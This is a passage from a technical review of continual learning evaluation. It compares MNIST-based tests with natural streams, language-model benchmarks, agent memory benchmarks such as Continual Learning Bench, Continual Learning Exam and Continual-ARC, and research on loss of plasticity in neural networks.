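A direct test would run the same methods under the same tuning rules on the MNIST tests and on a natural stream, then compare the rankings. Each of the CLEAR, Wild-Time and TiC-LM experiments used only its own data, so the evidence has to come from comparing separate results. The next table shows how many points each method gained over fine-tuning. The MNIST figures are gains in final average accuracy from the experiments of van de Ven and colleagues described earlier, and the CLEAR figures are gains in accuracy on earlier periods.

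| Stream | EWC | LwF | Replay of stored images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST with task labels | 14.7 | 15.3 | 14.7 |
| Split MNIST, even or odd | 2.9 | 11.1 | 33.6 |
| Permuted MNIST with task labels | 13.0 | −12.0 | – |
| CLEAR | 0.7 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

Permuted MNIST is misleading about LwF, which did worse than no protection there but came first on CLEAR. The even-or-odd version of Split MNIST is the closest match to CLEAR's scenario. EWC helped little on both, but replay beat LwF by 22 points on this version of Split MNIST and was about level with it on CLEAR. GDumb came first on multi-headed Split MNIST and last on CLEAR.

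But methods also rank differently from one natural stream to another. LwF did as well as replay on CLEAR but was useless on TiC-LM. The only result that holds across CLEAR, TiC-LM and the single-headed versions of Split MNIST is that replay preserves old knowledge better than EWC. These comparisons also differ in many other ways, including the networks and how researchers tuned each method. Cha and Cho found that rankings can change even between two sets of ImageNet classes, so some of these differences in ranking may have little to do with how natural a stream is.

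Korte and colleagues conclude that a comparison of methods on one benchmark holds only for that benchmark, unless readers know how the settings differ. A researcher can use Split MNIST to rule out methods that fail in the relevant scenario, but needs a data stream similar to the application's to choose between the methods that pass.

### When old performance is worth keeping

Final average accuracy gives every past task the same weight as the current one. That is reasonable if old situations return, but it can penalize a model for adapting to change. Yao and colleagues note that the phrase "neural network attack" was once used mainly in computer security and later became common in machine learning. A model that learns the new usage may lose accuracy on old paper titles, which is harmless for someone sorting this week's papers. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that some forgetting is desirable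 when old data are sparse and the model fits them poorly.

Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, work out when old data help. They compare a joint learner, which trains on every task so far, with an independent learner, which resets its weights at each new task and trains only on that. Both make the same number of updates. The measure is the average error on the current task while learning it, and the benefit of the past is

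$$\text{TE} = \text{error of the independent learner} - \text{error of the joint learner}$$

When TE is positive, old data help. They give the joint learner useful knowledge at the start of each task, but if the tasks conflict, they also bias it away from the best solution for the current one. The independent learner starts worse but avoids this bias. If the conflict leaves a lasting error, there is a critical task duration beyond which old data do more harm than good.

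Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinic wants to predict the average length of a hospital stay, which was 10 days in the first year, 12 in the second and 14 in the third. A joint learner that weights the years equally predicts 12 for the third year, so its squared error is 4. An independent learner averages only the third year's patients. If the variance between patients is 36, its expected squared error after $n$ patients is $36/n$, which is below 4 after more than nine patients. But its early errors are large, so its average error since the start of the year doesn't drop below 4 until the 39th patient. If the year has fewer patients than that, the clinic should use all three years of data.

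Training on a window of recent tasks is an intermediate choice, and it beat both extremes in Lanzillota and colleagues' experiments with controlled drift. They limit their claims to settings where only performance on incoming data matters. Joint training remains the right standard where remembering is valuable in itself.

In TiC-LM, replaying old data helps on some subjects and hurts on others. Li and colleagues tested their models on the documentation of two Python libraries, NumPy (from 1995) and PyTorch (from 2016). They compared continued training without replay to replay that divides the training tokens equally among all snapshots so far. On the scale used above, where lower is better, replay improved the score for current NumPy documentation from 0.070 to 0.038 but worsened it for PyTorch from −0.002 to 0.119. Snapshots from before 2016 contain almost nothing useful about PyTorch, and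 training on them leaves fewer tokens for newer pages. Replay also helped with questions about mathematics and hurt with questions about programming on Stack Overflow.

Even one model may need to keep old knowledge in some areas and replace it in others, and a single average over all past data would hide this. An evaluator can decide in advance which old data still matter and report old and new performance separately for each area. For example, a building-site camera must keep recognizing hard hats because workers still wear them. A model that answers questions about software needs last year's manual only for people who still run last year's version.

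## Testing pretrained models and agents that learn in use

Researchers usually start Split MNIST and Permuted MNIST from random weights, so the network learns everything it can do with digits during the test. A pretrained model may have learned some of the tested material beforehand. For example, a model that answers questions about software has often been trained on several versions of the manual. Its high score may come from the stream or from pretraining, and final average accuracy can't separate the two.

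### Test material the model already knows

A frozen model can top a continual learning benchmark without learning anything from it. OpenAI trained CLIP on images and captions from the internet, and it classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the candidate classes. According to *CLIP model is an Efficient Continual Learner* (2022), CLIP beat the best continual learning methods of the time on class-incremental ImageNet and domain-incremental CORe50, with no training on the stream and no stored images. Because CLIP never changes, it can't forget, and it has nothing to learn if it can already name the classes. The paper warns that CLIP may have seen some of those classes in pretraining. The frozen features described earlier have the same advantage, although the linear classifier on top of them does learn from the stream.

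*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports a search of CLIP's pretraining data for near-copies of the images in 35 test datasets. The search found none for nine of the datasets. The median overlap was 2.2 percent, and the highest was 21.5 percent, for a dataset drawn from YFCC100M, a large Flickr collection that also supplied part of CLIP's pretraining data. CLEAR and CLOC come from the same collection, so a method that starts from CLIP may already have been trained on some of their photographs.

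A copy of a test image in the training data doesn't always help, because its caption may be unrelated to the test question. But *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that a model of the same kind did better on leaked images, even when the copies were only near-identical. Outsiders usually can't check for leaks, because companies seldom disclose everything their models trained on. An evaluator can still run the pretrained model on the whole test before any learning and report how far the score rises from that baseline.

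### TRACE and forgetting in language models

For *TRACE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for datasets that language models had probably not trained on. Earlier tests used sequences of well-known text classification datasets, such as news topics and product reviews, many of which developers had since used to teach models to follow instructions. TRACE has eight less familiar datasets with 5,000 training examples each. The tasks include classifying statements from the US central bank, summarizing city council meetings, completing Python code and doing arithmetic.

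Wang and colleagues trained five chat models on the eight tasks in turn. The table gives the average score after the last task for two of them.

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| No training, six examples in the prompt | 38.9 | 46.9 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 48.7 | 51.7 |
| Fine-tuning small added matrices (LoRA) | 12.7 | 31.6 |
| Replay of 10 percent of old data | 55.5 | 56.9 |

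All five models ended up performing worse after LoRA fine-tuning than they did without further training. Replay did best every time, as it usually does on class-incremental Split MNIST.

Comparing a pretrained model's scores on general tests before and after training on a sequence of new tasks shows whether it has lost skills that those tasks don't cover. In one such comparison, the accuracy of the 13-billion-weight LLaMA-2 model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 28.8 to 2 percent. The MNIST tests can't reveal this kind of loss because the network has no other skills.

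Some of the fall may come from a change in how the model answers rather than from lost knowledge. The answers in TRACE's two arithmetic datasets are bare numbers, so training on them may teach a model to skip the intermediate steps that GSM8K problems need. Wang and colleagues found that models kept more of their abilities when the training answers included reasoning. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes later work by Zheng and colleagues, who found that part of the forgetting measured in language models is recoverable and that freezing the bottom layers largely prevents it. Scoring rules can also make a right answer look like forgetting if it is in the wrong format. *SAE-FD* (2026), which still uses TRACE, counts a classification answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly.

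TRACE's protection against contamination also weakens over time, because its datasets are public and newer models may have trained on them. TiC-LM, described earlier, tests forgetting in pretraining rather than fine-tuning. Most of the newest benchmarks instead test systems whose weights don't change.

### Learning without changing the weights

Hou and colleagues point out that classical continual learning assumed, without saying so, that learning happens in a training stage before deployment, that gradients drive the changes, and that the weights store the result. None of these assumptions has to hold for an agent, a language model that works through a task by calling tools and reading the results. The program around the model, called the harness, controls what goes into the prompt and what is saved between tasks. If an agent finds that a company's database stores prices in cents, it can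 retain this by keeping the earlier exchange in its prompt (in-context learning) or by writing a note that the harness adds to the prompt next time.

An agent that learns by saving notes while its weights stay fixed can't suffer catastrophic forgetting in those weights. But its harness may not retrieve the right note, or the note may be out of date. A test therefore has to measure whether the agent's experience helped, wherever the agent stored it.

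### What a test of learning from experience needs

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions that every task must meet. First, any system must start well below the best possible score, and the knowledge it lacks must be something it couldn't have learned in pretraining. Second, the instances of the task must share a structure that the system can discover and reuse. Third, the environment must give feedback, such as error messages or scores, that makes earlier instances useful for later ones.

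Running an existing benchmark in sequence is not enough to meet these conditions. In Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), a talk transcript, Asawa gives the example of a mathematics competition, where solving the first problem is unlikely to help with the second.

Even when a task meets the conditions, a high score may only mean that the model is strong. Asawa and colleagues therefore run every system twice. The stateful run lets it carry anything from one instance to the next, and the stateless run wipes its memory before each instance. With $r$ for average reward and $r_{\max}$ for the highest reward obtainable, the normalized gain is

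$$\hat g = \frac{r_{\text{stateful}} - r_{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{stateless}}}$$

If a system scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum score is 1, memory provides 0.15/0.60, or 25 percent, of the possible improvement.

### The conditions applied to the MNIST tests

Split MNIST leaves room to improve only for a network that starts from random weights, because any current model that accepts images can already read handwritten digits. Permuted MNIST is better in this respect, because no model can have trained on a pixel order that the experimenter draws at test time.

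The tasks within each test share some structure. The digits in Split MNIST are all made of similar strokes, and a clever learner could try to unscramble the pixel orderings in Permuted MNIST. But neither test rewards a learner for using that structure, because each task comes with enough data to learn it from scratch. Every training image also comes with feedback in the form of a label, but knowing which images are 0s and 1s gives a learner almost no information about which are 2s and 3s.

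The gain formula puts a number on this. The five separate small networks that van de Ven and colleagues ran on task-incremental Split MNIST are the equivalent of a stateless run, because nothing passes from one task to the next. They scored 99.57 percent and EWC 99.06, so EWC's normalized gain is

$$\frac{99.06 - 99.57}{100 - 99.57} = \frac{-0.51}{0.43} \approx -1.2$$

or minus 120 percent. For LwF, which scored 99.60 percent, the gain is 7 percent. With less than half a point of room, such percentages are mostly noise, and this is what the headroom condition is meant to prevent.

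### Continual Learning Bench

The benchmark has six tasks with 301 instances in all. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

| Task | Length | What a learner can carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a database | 40 questions | Table names, units and other quirks |
| Fixing bugs in two code libraries | 19 bugs | Where the relevant code and tests are |
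| Mapping occupied radio channels | 90 scans | Channels that are silent at the moment |
| Playing poker against fixed strategies | 120 hands | Each opponent's habits |
| Estimating survival from medical studies | 20 reports | Factors that matter in every study |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 years | Growth rates and the effect of prices |

In the database task, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward for a correct answer is the fraction of queries it didn't use. The column names are obscure, and one product group stores prices in cents while the others use dollars. An agent that remembers these details needs fewer queries later. After question 20 the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

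Asawa and colleagues tested 12 systems, all with frozen weights. The simplest keeps the entire history in the prompt. Others add a memory system. One gives the model a notepad to rewrite, Mem0 extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook after every instance. The 12 also include the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The table gives scores in percent, averaged over the six tasks, and the cost of a full run in dollars. A reward of zero matches GPT-5.4 without memory, and a gain of zero matches the system's own stateless run.

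| System | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 | 30.4 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 | 38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 | 18.3 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 14.3 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 14.6 | 27.2 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | 62.8 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 | 31.5 |

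Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning does better than dedicated memory systems. The evidence is good for the notepad and ACE but weak for Mem0, which matched the full history on gain with the same model. Mem0's reward was lower, but the difference is within the uncertainty, which is ±9 points for the full history and ±6 for Mem0. On the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, where the scores differ slightly from the paper's, Mem0 leads on gain, 22.4 percent to 18.9. The stated uncertainty is also too small, because each system had only one stateless run per task.

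Memory can also do harm, however. At poker, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds over the 120 hands with no memory of earlier hands, 340 with the full history, and only 115 with its own notepad. In the survival task, an agent decided at its fifteenth report that 28 of the 36 patient groups it had to estimate belonged to "a different study schema". It gave them all the same figures, although earlier studies had contained the variables it needed. Asawa suggests that an agent may find it harder to revise a belief once it has written it down.

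The short sequences also favor systems that keep the full history. Split MNIST similarly favors keeping past data, since a few thousand stored images are enough to match joint training. Asawa asks whether in-context learning would get worse over hundreds or thousands of instances, which the benchmark can't yet test. The systems use models released between December 2025 and April 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of how the newest models would perform.

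### Continual Learning Exam

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) is larger and closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks covering 89 occupations, each with five levels that the agent must pass in order. In one task, a chip team uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent lists the later bug fixes that affect the team's chips. It then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares a security review, and writes a notice for customers about chips already sold. Each level draws on the results of earlier ones.

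An evaluation agent grades each submission against a checklist averaging 27 items, and the submission passes only if it meets every item. The exam's developers ran 17 combinations of harness and model through all 120 tasks in one fixed order, once with a single submission per level and once with a second attempt. Before the second attempt, the tested agent is told which category of the checklist it failed. The table gives the percentage of levels passed for six combinations, with results from the two-attempt run in the last two columns.

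| Agent | One attempt | Two attempts | Tasks with all five levels passed | Cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 42.2 | 47.7 | 23.3 | 721 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 27.0 | 40.2 | 19.2 | 506 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.8 | 33.2 | 17.5 | 211 |
| Hermes-Agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3 | 33.7 | 15.8 | 395 |
| Hermes-Agent, Hy3 | 20.3 | 27.3 | 10.0 | 16 |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18.7 | 24.0 | 5.8 | 212 |

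The second attempt raised the scores of 16 of the 17 combinations, with a median gain of 5.3 points across all 17. But this gain measures the value of a hint and another try, which could also help an agent with no long-term memory. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that isolating retained knowledge would take a matching run that resets the harness before each task. Without one, the scores can't distinguish a strong model that learns nothing from a weaker one that learns a lot.

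With two attempts, Opus 5 passed the first level in 86 percent of tasks and the fifth in 23 percent, but a level the agent never reaches counts as failed. Among tasks where it had passed the previous level, it passed the second level 66 percent of the time, the third 69, the fourth 85 and the fifth 70. Its chances didn't fall steadily as the work accumulated, although the tasks where it reached the later levels were probably the ones that suited it best.

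One item wrongly marked "fail" fails the whole level, so small grading errors matter. The evaluation agent agreed with human graders on 96.9 percent of checklist items. If its disagreements fell at random, a 27-item checklist would contain at least one disagreement more than half the time. Disagreements probably cluster in a few difficult submissions, so the true effect is smaller, but agreement on individual items still overstates how reliable the grading is for whole levels.

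### Continual-ARC

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, November 2026) returns to small, tightly controlled artificial tasks, closer to the MNIST tests. It uses ARC puzzles, in which the solver must work out a rule that turns one grid of colored squares into another. The stream has 200 puzzles from 25 rules. Each rule comes up eight times, often after long gaps, and always with a new grid, so the agent can't reuse an old answer.

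The agent can buy up to eight worked examples per puzzle, at a cost of one each, and a wrong answer also costs one. An unsolved puzzle costs the maximum of 16. An agent that buys three examples and makes one mistake before solving the puzzle has used 4/16, or 25 percent, of its budget. After the stream, Lenton and colleagues freeze the system and test it on 100 new puzzles from the 25 familiar rules and on 100 puzzles with rules it has never met. Each result is the share of the budget that learning saved,

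$$S = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}$$

where $U$ is the learner's average spending and $U_0$ is that of the same system with its memory wiped before every puzzle.

They compared a general-purpose harness with two simple methods. One stores the examples it has bought for each rule and shows them to the model again for free. The other also asks the model to write a program for each rule and reuses the program. Another method trains the weights of the smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to imitate what the larger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, would have done in the same situation.

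| Method | Qwen, familiar rules | Qwen, new rules | GLM, familiar rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness with its own memory | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| Stored examples | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.44 |
| Stored programs | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Trained weights | 0.57 | 0.29 | – |

With both models, the harness did worse than a simple store of examples. GLM had written down a rule for every task, but the harness showed it only six notes per puzzle, chosen before the next puzzle was known, and the right note appeared on 40 of 154 returns. When Lenton and colleagues told GLM to write, check and save a program for each rule, its saving rose to 0.74. So the harness could store what the agent needed, but its standard instructions didn't lead the agent to store it.

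Only weight training helped on new rules, which suggests that notes preserve particular solutions while training can improve general skill. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the training relied on a stronger model that had read expert guidance, and Lenton and colleagues' attempts to train Qwen without a teacher failed. Part of the gain also came from learning to use the harness. Untrained Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles in the harness and 31 in a plain loop without tools. After training, it solved 47 to 52 in the harness, so it had also learned something about the puzzles.

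*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) has agents replay unfamiliar games and includes a baseline that keeps nothing between episodes. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives an agent a series of small machine learning research projects, each with a fixed budget, and measures how earlier projects change the agent's starting point, search and final result.

### The same standards as for the toy tests

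The new benchmarks share some faults with the MNIST tests. The table compares them on the points that caused most trouble there.

| Benchmark | Simplest comparison | Information given away | Length | Is forgetting measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Examples in the prompt | Fixed task order | 8 tasks | Yes |
| Continual Learning Bench | Full history, and a reset run | Instance boundaries | 12 to 120 instances per task | Partly |
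| Continual Learning Exam | Other full harnesses | Task and level boundaries | 600 levels | No |
| Continual-ARC | Stored examples, and a reset run | Name of the rule | 200 puzzles | Partly |

Continual-ARC gives the agent the most information about its task. Each puzzle comes with a label for its rule, which makes the benchmark task-incremental in the terms used for Split MNIST. Lenton and colleagues include the label because a grid alone doesn't always show which rule applies. But the stores of examples and programs depend on the label, and they might do much worse if the agent had to recognize the rule. The test on new rules avoids this problem because there is no earlier rule to look up. The Continual Learning Bench paper describes the agent as having to detect the database change, but Asawa says in his talk that the model is told about it. An evaluator could run that task with and without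 telling the model, as Farquhar and Gal did with task labels.

Cost limits how often researchers can repeat a test. A run of Split MNIST takes minutes, so 20 runs per method are routine. A full run of Continual Learning Bench costs between 8 and 63 dollars, and Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times, with the instances in different orders where the task allowed. A run of Continual Learning Exam costs up to 721 dollars, and its developers used a single order throughout, so a lead of a point or two on that benchmark may be due to chance.

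Forgetting gets the least attention. Asawa and colleagues split each system's gain into a part from the first instance after the conditions change and a part from all later instances. They call the first part stability, but it mostly measures whether old knowledge transfers to new conditions. Poker comes closer to testing memory because two of the opponents return later. In Continual-ARC the rules return after gaps, but a poor score on a returning rule could mean that the agent forgot it or never learned it. The accuracy matrix described at the start would distinguish these cases. Agent benchmarks could fill in its last row by testing fresh instances of early tasks at the end of the run. *Continual Learning Exam* already lets evaluators repeat or interleave parts of a task, although its main experiments don't.

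### Environments that an agent never finishes learning

All these benchmarks end after a fixed number of tasks. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is the wrong model for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its own actions. They adopt a definition by Abel and colleagues, under which a problem is continual if the best agents never stop learning. A checkers program can stop learning once it has solved the game, but a recommendation system can't, because its own suggestions change what people like. An agent may also need to keep learning because the world changes by itself, the operator's goals shift, or situations arise that training never covered.

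Behdin and colleagues draw part of their evidence from deployed systems. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, collects feedback and updates its model about every two hours. After learning this way, it made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders learns from each match, and brought in more than 30 million dollars a year in extra revenue. These figures show that learning in use can help, but not how much of the benefit the companies could have gained by simply retraining more often. Behdin and colleagues also ran a small simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint. A fixed controller failed as friction built up, while one that kept learning maintained its performance.

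Current benchmarks for such agents mostly add changes to ordinary environments, for example by switching between Atari games or altering the rewards. Behdin and colleagues call for environments so rich that a larger agent always does better and no finite agent ever finishes learning. Taken literally, Permuted MNIST almost meets this requirement, since it can supply new pixel orderings forever and no network could store them all. But if old orderings never return, an agent loses nothing by starting from scratch each time. An endless environment therefore also needs recurring structure, which the conditions of Continual Learning Bench require.

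Companies reasonably object that they can test a fixed system thoroughly before release, but not one that keeps changing. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed system also becomes unsafe as the world changes, and they recommend continuous monitoring with a fallback version ready. Before launching its learning system globally, Lyft compared it with the old one by alternating between them in live use. Evaluation of a system that learns in use therefore has to continue after release.

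Meinert and colleagues add three conditions for the test itself. The agent should get no task labels or boundaries, it should have one uninterrupted run in which nothing undoes its mistakes, and it should learn throughout. Each of the agent benchmarks above fails at least one of these conditions. Continual Learning Bench resets the poker stacks after every hand, and Continual Learning Exam starts each task with fresh files and databases. Some focused experiments meet all three, including one in which an agent in a simulated world keeps learning while the rewards change without warning. Meinert and colleagues also list ten properties a lifelong agent should have, including bounded memory, long-term planning and the ability to keep learning. They know of no published evaluation in which a single agent shows all ten.

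## When the two MNIST tests are still worth running

Split MNIST and Permuted MNIST still have advantages over the agent benchmarks. Their runs are short and easy to repeat, everyone has the same images, and an experimenter can change one thing at a time. Much of the evidence against the two tests came from running them, including the experiments in which Farquhar and Gal dropped their requirements one by one.

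The two MNIST tests are good for finding out why a method fails. They may also be good for deciding which methods deserve a larger experiment, but that depends on how much we can learn from a pass or a failure.

### Failing is more informative than passing

Nearly every method passes multi-headed Split MNIST, so we learn almost nothing from a pass. Single-headed Split MNIST, with ten shared output units and no task label, is harder to pass, and a failure on it should count for more.

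Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research group has 100 candidate methods for class-incremental learning, and 20 of them would work on a large stream of photographs. The table shows how many of those 20, and how many of the other 80, get each result.

| Result | Would work on photographs | Would not | Share that would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the multi-headed version | 20 | 76 | 21% |
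| Passes the single-headed version | 19 | 40 | 32% |
| Fails the single-headed version | 1 | 40 | 2% |

Before any test, a method has a 20 percent chance of working. Passing the multi-headed version hardly changes that. Passing the single-headed version raises the chance only modestly, because methods like OWM and RanDumb do well on it but much worse on photographs. But failing the single-headed version nearly rules a method out.

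The argument depends on the one method in the bottom row, which fails on digits but would work at scale. Nobody seems to have measured how common such methods are. A group that drops every method that fails on MNIST never learns which of them would have worked at scale, so most counterexamples to the rule probably go unrecorded.

There is good reason to expect the number to be small for penalty methods. Lesort and colleagues proved that a penalty can't guarantee that a network will tell old classes from new ones. The proof holds for networks of any size, so the failure carries over to larger problems. EWC, for example, also failed on class-incremental CIFAR-100.

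Other results may come from the small scale itself. Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity*, compared networks that start small and activate more hidden units during training with networks that start large and remove them. On single-headed Split MNIST, every version fell to near chance without replay, and growing and pruning scored about the same with replay of 50 stored images per class. On CIFAR-100 photographs, with a convolutional network that ended up using half of its adjustable units, growing reached 54.3 percent and pruning 50.2. The lead disappeared when they retrained the final networks from scratch, so it came from the training process. Split MNIST was too easy to show this difference, and a researcher who tested only on it would have concluded that growing and pruning work equally well.

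A method can also fail one of these tests because the test's scenario differs from the one the method is meant for. EWC does not help on class-incremental Split MNIST, but it reduced forgetting in TiC-LM's language models, which predict tokens from the same vocabulary throughout.

A failure on single-headed Split MNIST is a good reason to drop a method only if the application is also class-incremental. The researcher should also check that plain replay passes in the same code and that the method fails across a wide range of settings. A method that adapts pretrained features needs a different test, because a network that starts from random weights has no such features.

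### Loss of plasticity

Permuted MNIST is also used to study loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn new tasks after many earlier ones. A network can lose plasticity whether or not it has forgotten the old tasks.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem on three kinds of image data. In Continual ImageNet, each task is to tell two classes of photograph apart, with 600 training images per class and 250 passes over them. The tasks don't get harder over time, so a fall in accuracy means the network is learning less well. Networks reached up to 88 percent accuracy on the early tasks. By the 2,000th, they did about as well as a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers.

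In the second experiment, a network learned CIFAR-100 five classes at a time and kept training on the old classes, so forgetting could not explain a drop in accuracy. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch on the same classes. It began to fall behind after 40 classes, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5 percent lower.

The third, Online Permuted MNIST, took little enough compute for a systematic study. Dohare and colleagues generated 800 pixel orderings, each a separate task, and showed the network all 60,000 training images under each ordering, one at a time and in a single pass. The network had three hidden layers, with 2,000 units each in the main runs, and received no signal when the ordering changed. Its score on each task was its online accuracy, the share of images it classified correctly as they arrived.

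Accuracy rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily. It fell most steeply in narrow networks, but even a network with 10,000 units per layer lost some accuracy. The decline occurred whether the pixel order changed every 10,000 images or every million.

Permuted MNIST is a poor test of forgetting because its tasks have so little in common, but this makes it useful for testing loss of plasticity. Every pixel ordering is equally hard, and earlier orderings help little with later ones, so a decline in accuracy on new tasks must come from the state of the network. The usual short versions of the test can't show this decline. A run of ten orderings may end while accuracy is still rising, and Split MNIST has only five tasks. Dohare and colleagues note that loss of plasticity may not occur over a small number of tasks.

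### What changes inside the network

Only the network's weights differ between the first task and the 800th, so Dohare and colleagues looked for changes there and found three. The first was dead units. A standard rectified linear unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If that happens for every image, its gradient is zero and its incoming weights stop changing. At one learning rate, up to 25 percent of the units had died after 800 tasks.

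The second was that the weights grew larger, which tends to slow learning. The third was a fall in effective rank, which measures how many different signals a layer produces. If $\sigma_k$ is the strength of a layer's output along its $k$-th independent direction, then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97 percent of the total strength and the other three have 1 percent each, the effective rank is about 1.2, and most of the layer's units are redundant.

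Standard tools such as Adam, dropout and a form of normalization made the loss of plasticity worse, while pulling all weights toward zero reduced it. The paper's own method, continual backpropagation, resets a few of the least useful units to random values during training. With 2,000 units per layer and a replacement rate of one in a million per image, it replaces one unit per layer every 500 images. At that rate, accuracy didn't decline.

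Researchers still disagree about what causes loss of plasticity. Prakash, He and colleagues, in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, argue that most of the useful directions of curvature in the loss have vanished by the time a new task starts, so gradient descent makes little progress. Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026), in *SingularClip*, blame weight matrices that come to pass signals strongly in a few directions and weakly in the rest. They tested this on ordinary MNIST by starting networks with a chosen number of strong directions, and found that networks with fewer strong directions needed more steps to fit the training images. This kind of experiment is easy to run on MNIST but would be hard to run on a large language model.

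### The protocol in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly shorten each task. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Lillo and Cheney, 2025) used five tests that gave the network no signal when the task changed.

| Test | What changes | Images per task | Passes | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | Pixel order | 10,000 | 1 | 500 |
| Random-label MNIST | Labels | 1,200 | 400 | 50 |
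| Random-label CIFAR | Labels | 1,200 | 400 | 50 |
| 5+1 CIFAR | Classes, five and one in turn | 2,500 or 500 | About 10 or 50 | 30 |
| Continual ImageNet | Pairs of classes | 1,200 | 10 | 500 |

This version of Permuted MNIST shows the network 5 million images, about a tenth of the original's 48 million. The random-label tests use the same images in every task but give each one a new random label each time, and the network has to memorize the new labels.

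Lillo and Cheney compared activation functions, the rules that turn a unit's input into its output. Leaky ReLU, for example, lets part of a negative input through instead of outputting zero, so its units can't die in the same way. The table gives online accuracy in percent, averaged over all tasks. The last row shows one of their own designs.

| Activation | Permuted MNIST | Random-label MNIST | Random-label CIFAR | 5+1 CIFAR | Continual ImageNet |
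|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 78.85 | 20.03 | 25.79 | 4.76 | 73.71 |
| Sigmoid | 76.96 | 79.59 | 52.24 | 1.79 | 63.89 |
| CELU | 82.93 | 37.16 | 29.64 | 54.23 | 81.15 |
| Leaky ReLU | 84.14 | 91.53 | 98.34 | 48.86 | 85.28 |
| Randomized Smooth-Leaky | 84.26 | 93.33 | 98.42 | 57.01 | 86.23 |

The best activation design beats ReLU by about 5 points on Permuted MNIST and by 73 on random-label MNIST. The ranking also changes, with sigmoid units slightly worse than ReLU on Permuted MNIST but 60 points better on random-label MNIST. Running Permuted MNIST alone would have made the choice of activation seem minor.

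An average over all tasks can also hide a decline in accuracy. A network whose accuracy falls steadily from 90 to 70 percent has the same average as one that stays at 80, but only the first has lost plasticity. An evaluation therefore also needs a curve of accuracy per task.

The number of tasks varies widely between papers. Kastner and colleagues repeated every experiment 30 times but used only 100 orderings, also with 10,000 images each, so a decline that takes 300 tasks to develop wouldn't appear in their runs. *Plasticity of Growing and Elastic Neural Networks in Online Continual Learning* (2026) still shows the images one at a time, and adds a permuted Fashion-MNIST. *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) reproduced the decline in the original network and then tried a transformer with replay on the same stream. It left out two other kinds of network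 because they were too slow to train, so long runs of Permuted MNIST aren't always quick.

### Relearning everything at once

Kastner and colleagues point out that different tests force a network to relearn different parts. Permuted MNIST requires a new representation for every task. A random-label task, they argue, can be solved by keeping the representation and rearranging the last layer. That is strictly true only when whole classes swap labels, as in the Shuffle CIFAR-10 test used in *NeuMoSync* (Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026). If every picture gets its own new label, changing the last layer is enough only if the hidden features still distinguish individual pictures.

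Even so, most real changes fall between the two. When the diagnostic system moves to a second hospital, most of what it has learned about symptoms still applies, and a good method would keep that and adjust the rest. A method that does this gains little on Permuted MNIST. Dohare and colleagues note that a network reset to random weights before every pixel ordering would stay at its first-task accuracy, while accuracy under ordinary training eventually declines. Continual backpropagation did better than resetting, so the orderings aren't completely unrelated, but a network can gain little from earlier ones.

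Kastner and colleagues found that resetting performed worst on tests that a network can't solve within a single task, such as random-label CIFAR, where retaining something from earlier tasks helped. Shuffling only part of the image, the control on task similarity described earlier, also leaves the network something useful to retain. Razavi Rohani and colleagues use Permuted MNIST only to test how quickly a network adapts, and measure plasticity with random-label and shuffled-label tasks.

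### Task labels and small samples in 2026

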